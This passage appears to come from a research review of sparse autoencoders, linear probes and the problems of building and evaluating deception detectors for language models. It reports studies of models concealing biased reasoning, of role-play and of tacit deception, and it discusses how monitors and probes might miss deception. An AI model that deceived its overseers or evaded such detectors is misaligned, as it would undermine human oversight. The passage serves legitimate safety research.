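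A commenter under that post doubted that even an ideal SAE would do well in these tests, because all the tasks used the same layer and the model might represent some of the concepts at other layers or not at all. In those cases, a linear probe can still combine many weakly related directions, which a sparse probe can't do. A reply conceded that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery, but said that a tool is much less useful in practice if it captures the model's concepts and misses the ones people want.

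The interpretability researcher Sam Marks made the related criticism that the harmful-intent test tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. In Marks's view, a fairer test would let people read the latents' labels and decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person to rank the latents by relevance. Dropping the lower-ranked latents raised the OOD score by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but most of the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data remained.

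Marks also argued that interpretability doesn't have to be exhaustive or exact. Marks agreed that anyone who had hoped for a full catalogue of a model's concepts should now expect less, but thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. The team's own test rests on a similar principle, so the disagreement is mostly about which tasks to try.

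Marks prefers tasks where nobody has data that isolates the problem. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely partly on gender. Someone who knows this can find the latents for gender and switch them off, without needing any biographies labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well in this case, which made the result less impressive as evidence for SAEs.

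### Discovering unknown concepts

Unlike a linear probe, an SAE can find concepts that nobody was looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this difference explains most of the conflicting results. Three of the five authors also wrote the theory of atomic features described above. *Position* points out that in the tasks where SAEs did worse, such as detection and steering, a person names the concept at the start. SAEs have done better at questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline.

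Errors also matter less in discovery than in detection, where every miss makes the detector less reliable. If a latent for surprise seems to predict clicks, researchers can label the headlines for surprise themselves and check whether those labels predict clicks too. They no longer need the latent after that, so it doesn't matter if it missed some surprising headlines.

Smith and Nanda supervised a project on this use of SAEs, which its lead authors first described in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (August 2025). For the resulting paper, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of an SAE's roughly 65,000 latents activated on each one. They then compared collections of texts by how often each latent activated.

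They used this method to find that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. They also had a language model read the texts and propose differences. The SAE found larger differences, and the language model cost two to eight times as much. In another test, they hid 10 texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE recovered the combinations, but the language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

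This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for exploring text. It is weaker evidence that they reveal how a model works, because Llama was used only to process texts that other models or people had written. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. Filtering harmful requests is one such problem, and a developer who has good examples of these requests still has little reason to prefer an SAE to a linear probe.

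### Could better SAEs close the gap?

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) added evidence on known concepts and challenged the poor steering results of Wu and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the topic tags that users gave posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting the model to mention the topic.

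This suggests that bad labels had caused part of the earlier failure. But the new method needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to do without, and it keeps only topics that the SAE already represents well. These topics may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the original ones.

A latent that is easy to label isn't necessarily good for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked the SAEs by interpretability and by how well they steered. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 65% of pairs of SAEs. When the team used only the latents that steered best, the correlation disappeared.

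It's also hard to tell whether SAEs are improving. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, including the Gated SAE, and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin tested six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. SAEs could score worse on two of them the longer they trained, and Chanin recommends dropping both. The most reliable measure was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. It could distinguish very different SAEs but was less reliable for variants of the same design, so researchers could easily miss a series of small improvements.

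In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on what limits SAEs. They created artificial activations from known concepts and kept some combinations of those concepts out of the training data. For example, if concept A always appears with concept B during training, a probe for A can rely partly on B, and it will then fail when A appears with C instead. Linear probes failed in this way too, so their near-perfect score on harmful intent may not carry over to every kind of unfamiliar data.

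When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions and used a search algorithm to work out which were active, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%. The same algorithm helped little with the directions an SAE had learned, because many of those were badly wrong. An older method for learning directions reached 92% with up to about 500 concepts, compared with 83% for linear probes, but it was less accurate than the probes with thousands of concepts. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% across eight datasets, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs, though none of these datasets tested new combinations.

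These results favour the explanations based on unclean or missing latents, which better training might fix. But the artificial activations were designed to be sums of a few concepts, as real activations would be if the strong LRH were true. The experiment therefore can't show whether harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts in a real model.

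## Can a model deceive without a deception feature?

Better SAEs wouldn't help if what people are looking for doesn't correspond to any particular part of the model. Smith raised this possibility in the 2024 essay, drawing on "Styles of Mental Representation", a 1982 paper in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against the assumption that a system can compute only with what it explicitly represents.

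### Explicit and tacit representation

A representation is explicit if some identifiable part of the system stands for the thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It is tacit if the system behaves accordingly but no part of it stands for the thing. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. The calculator explicitly represents its inputs, its answer and some interim results. But it doesn't look up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic without any part of them representing the rules. A calculator that used a table of sums would represent those sums explicitly, though the two calculators might look the same from the outside.

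An atom that stands for Arabic text is explicit in this sense. Smith thought one argument for larger SAEs assumed that all knowledge must be explicit. Language models can recall facts for which researchers have found no latent, and people took this as a sign that many features remained to be found. That conclusion follows only if a model needs a direction for every fact it knows.

Some philosophers use the word "representation" only for the explicit kind, but Smith didn't think this choice of wording mattered much. A bacterium has many separate behaviours that together help it spread its genes, though no part of it stands for that goal. Even if we say that the bacterium doesn't represent the goal, it still pursues it quite well.

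### The regress argument

Dennett's position rests on a regress argument, which Smith illustrated with the rule for moving a knight in chess:

1. Suppose a player can follow the rule only by consulting an inner representation of it.
2. Consulting a rule is also something the player can do well or badly. The player has to find the right rule, understand it and apply it to the board.
3. If that skill needs an inner representation too, the player must consult a second one, then a third, and so on.
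4. No finite player contains an endless series of representations. At some point, something in the player must simply act correctly without consulting anything.

So not everything a system can do rests on explicit representations. But the regress could end at very basic operations, such as adding numbers, while everything that matters for safety is explicitly represented at higher levels. The argument therefore can't show that deception, or any other particular state, is tacit.

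Smith later called the argument fatal to versions of the strong feature hypothesis that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. For example, saying that a model recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature is a poor explanation, because the feature might respond only to the alphabet or also to grammar.

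Calling the regress "fatal" may be too strong. A defender could accept that a network's weights operate tacitly and still hold that every variable they operate on is an atom with a clear meaning. The regress shows that a list of labelled atoms can't explain how a model understands anything, but it doesn't show that the list would be incomplete. Completeness is what matters to someone checking a model for deception.

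### A chess program's reasons

The chess example is meant to show that a list of features could leave something out. In it, a program must choose between moves A and B and looks one reply ahead. The opponent's two possible replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 1 to the program, and the two replies to B lead to positions worth 5 and −2. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth 1, B is worth −2, and the program plays A.

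Someone who inspects the program's memory will find those values and the choice of A, but not the reason, which might be that B leaves the queen exposed. With four final positions, a person could work this out from the tree. Smith's example was AlphaZero, which may choose a move because of a search 200 moves deep. AlphaZero also has a neural network that scores positions, so some of its chess knowledge is explicit, but much of its strength comes from the search. Smith accepted that some variable must record the decision, but the reasons for it may exist only at the level of the whole system.

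Dennett had used a similar case, in which a programmer said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although this was not written anywhere in the program. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described two ways this could happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move seems aggressive enough, which happens too often in the opening. Or its tactics might be so weak that good opponents can always force the queen out, so the tendency comes partly from how the opponents play. In either case, a search for a goal about the queen would find nothing.

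But Cummins also noted that a general rule, such as "deploy the highest-rated piece", could lead the program to store a goal about the queen while it runs. The goal would then be explicit during the game even though it appears nowhere in the code. Likewise, researchers who find no sign of deception in a model's weights would still have to check its activations while it deceives someone.

Smith offered the chess program only as an existence proof and acknowledged that it would be surprising to find an explicit tree search in a language model. The example shows that a system can act on reasons that none of its variables represents, but not how likely this is in a language model. A commenter wondered whether someone could build a toy model that represents something only tacitly. A trained network of that kind would be better evidence than the chess program.

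### Certifying a model by listing its features

The argument matters most for enumerative safety, the plan to certify a model as safe by reading through a full list of its features. The plan works only if the list is complete, the labels are correct, and the model can act dangerously only through features that a person would recognise as dangerous. If deception can be tacit, a model could deceive people even if the list had no feature for deception.

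Looking for examples of bad behaviour is still useful even if the argument is right. If a model has a latent for deceit and it fires, researchers learn something, whatever else the model does tacitly. But they can't conclude from an empty search that a model is safe. That would require showing that models must represent deception explicitly, and a collection of cases in which they do isn't enough.

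### From intentions to algorithms

Eleni Angelou and Smith applied this to deception in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. They distinguished the intentional level, which describes a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, from the algorithmic level, which describes how it computes. Strategic deception belongs to the intentional level, because the deceiver acts on beliefs about what other agents think and how they will respond. Interpretability research mostly works at the algorithmic level, so a detector based on it needs a way to get from algorithmic descriptions to intentional ones.

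The convenient case is a "simple correspondence", where one variable matches one intentional state. Many chat models have a refusal direction that reliably triggers a refusal, so researchers can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a reading along that direction. Angelou and Smith thought that much work on SAEs took this case for granted, and described three harder ones:

- The intentional state may consist of simpler intentional states, which break down further until they reach ones with simple correspondences.
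- The model may implement the same state in several overlapping ways. For example, it might retrieve a fact through different mechanisms depending on how someone phrases the question.
- The state may emerge from a process with no useful shorter description. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, patterns called gliders travel across the grid, but no rule mentions gliders.

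In the third case the state is tacit, and looking for the part that implements it may be a category mistake. Angelou and Smith borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

They had no research programme for that case. For the other cases, they suggested studying abilities that strategic deception probably needs, such as modelling the user or reasoning about the model's own situation. These abilities show up in ordinary use, so researchers could train classifiers for them without waiting for a model to scheme.

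A commenter suggested that a model's belief that Paris is the capital of France might correspond to something simple inside the model. If so, researchers could detect when a model says the opposite of what it believes. This would catch all intentional lying, including strategic deception if that is a kind of intentional lying.

Smith thought this was the right sort of plan but doubted the first premise. It may hold for static facts about the world but not for claims like "this safeguard is adequate" or "I can't find any security flaws in this program". The detector would also have to identify which belief is relevant to what the model is saying. And a model could mislead people by telling them what they want to hear without keeping track of whether it's true, which isn't lying in the usual sense.

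Another commenter objected that partial solutions could be very useful even without a general one. Smith conceded that the post may have been overconfident, and that a supervised probe for a particular undesirable behaviour might not require solving the general problem. The linear probe for harmful intent, for instance, worked without any theory of how Gemma represents intent. But Smith added that even a simple probe needs a definition of its target. Someone has to decide what the model believes before they can label its answer as a lie.

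### Three problems with labels

Smith took up the problem of labels nine months later with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that researchers can't tell whether a detector works without examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't yet have enough of these.

They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because it can't stop looking like a stick. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what another player believes, and only this kind of deception counts as strategic.

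The first problem is distinguishing strategic deception from a conditioned response. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The model may have planned to conceal its reasons or simply acquired a habit. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but one can't tell from the summaries alone. One can test the dog by checking whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical, and researchers can run similar tests on models by changing what a prompt implies about the reader.

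A second problem is that the model may be role-playing. The benchmark MASK gives a model a role and some facts, then pressures it to deny them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who had to reassure the president, it added stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. When the team asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. Like an actor on stage, a model playing a role may say false things without trying to deceive anyone, so a detector may be right not to flag these examples.

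A commenter on the paper questioned whether role-play is a clear category for language models. A person playing a role has a real character underneath it, but the helpful assistant may just be the persona a model adopts most often. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would drop a deceptive role when the stakes became real, which is hard to test without creating a dangerous situation.

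The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. To study this, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that it was Qwen, another company's model. Without this prompt, Gemini identifies itself as Gemini, so a simple labelling rule would count "I am Qwen" as a lie.

The team then told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. After the MASK prompts, it almost always returned to its usual identity. After the Qwen prompts, it usually kept saying it was Qwen, and the team could change this only with convincing evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the model returned to its usual identity after the follow-up. In a separate test, all four models rated the Qwen prompts much more plausible than the MASK prompts.

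Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain Qwen prompt probably changes Gemini's belief about itself, so its answer may be honest. They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, but thought the "Pretend" version counted against this. However, obedience could also explain the difference between the two versions. "Pretend" tells the model that it is playing a game, and an obedient model could reasonably let the user end a game while refusing to let the user override a plain statement from the developer. The experiment makes the label doubtful, which is enough for the paper's argument, but it doesn't establish what Gemini believes.

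All three problems arise because it is hard to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. If people know what a dog wants, they can often infer what it believes from what it does. But nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot also does little except talk, so researchers rarely see it act in a way that contradicts what it says.

### Ways around the labelling problems

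Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and found all of them useful but incomplete:

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** This drops the question of motive, but researchers still have to know what the model believes and whether fiction counts as false.
- **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch it.
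- **Train a known belief into a model.** Researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief, and training it to lie may only produce a reflex.
- **Study deception in realistic tasks.** Agents take actions that can contradict their words, but there are also more possible explanations for what they do.
- **Hope that detectors trained on simple deception generalise.** They might, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception.

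Sam Marks, a co-author of the lie-detection benchmark Liars' Bench, praised the paper and agreed that progress had been slow for the reasons it gave. But he was more optimistic about the first workaround. He thought that for many factual statements, researchers can measure whether a model believes them, and that a detector for statements a model believes to be false would be valuable even if it didn't detect intent. This is close to the shortcut that Smith had called a good research direction. They differ mainly on how many of the statements that matter are simple factual claims like "Paris is the capital of France".

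The paper's appendix suggests a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, so each should win half the time. If one player gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector probably works, though it might only have learned the game. In Werewolf, where some players have a secret role, a detector could do well by identifying who has that role rather than detecting lies. The team therefore recommends testing across related games.

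### What a detector could find inside a model

Even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee a working detector. A detector can generalise only if different cases of deception share something it can detect. Human interrogators, for example, rely on the fact that lying often causes stress. Smith and colleagues describe four possibilities for language models.

If models state their intention to deceive in their written reasoning, a monitor could detect deception by reading it. In late 2025 the team thought models mostly did this, because they struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. Detection could also work if some feature or circuit is reliably active whenever a model deceives, even if it doesn't cause the deception. A feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever makes them, would also help.

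The third is a model that is just a table of stored answers. Some of the answers might be deceptive, but nothing in the table would mark them as such. No real model could work this way, since a full table for GPT-3 would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The fourth possibility is tacit deception, which the team illustrates with chess. A program may play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, often enough that an opponent can learn to expect them. But the program may not need a feature for discovered attacks, because each one can result from a separate search. Deception could likewise be a real pattern in a model's behaviour without a common internal cause, so it isn't clear how well a probe trained on some instances would detect others. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models,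 but they think models that reason without words might come closer to it.

### Probes in 2026

Researchers have continued to build and test deception detectors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for targeted detectors over a single general one. A need for targeted detectors would be consistent with deception having no common mechanism, but it wouldn't show that deception is tacit, since a model could have ten kinds of deception and an explicit feature for each.

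*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts, and reports failures on role-play. The probes differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well they separate lying from accidental cues. Some developers present theirs as deception probes, although the training data in effect teaches the probes to detect lies.

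*Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on models of different sizes, including some that researchers trained to misbehave and whose beliefs they verified. This addresses one of the main complaints in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Knowing what a model believes lets researchers label a false answer as a lie, but to call it strategic deception, they also need to know what the model was trying to achieve.

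The research group EleutherAI noticed the same gap in a contest for lie detectors, where the lies often involved factual claims that a judge could check without understanding anyone's goals. While using AI agents for its own research, the group saw that lies can also arise from judgement calls about how to weigh evidence. A fact-checker would have trouble catching such lies.
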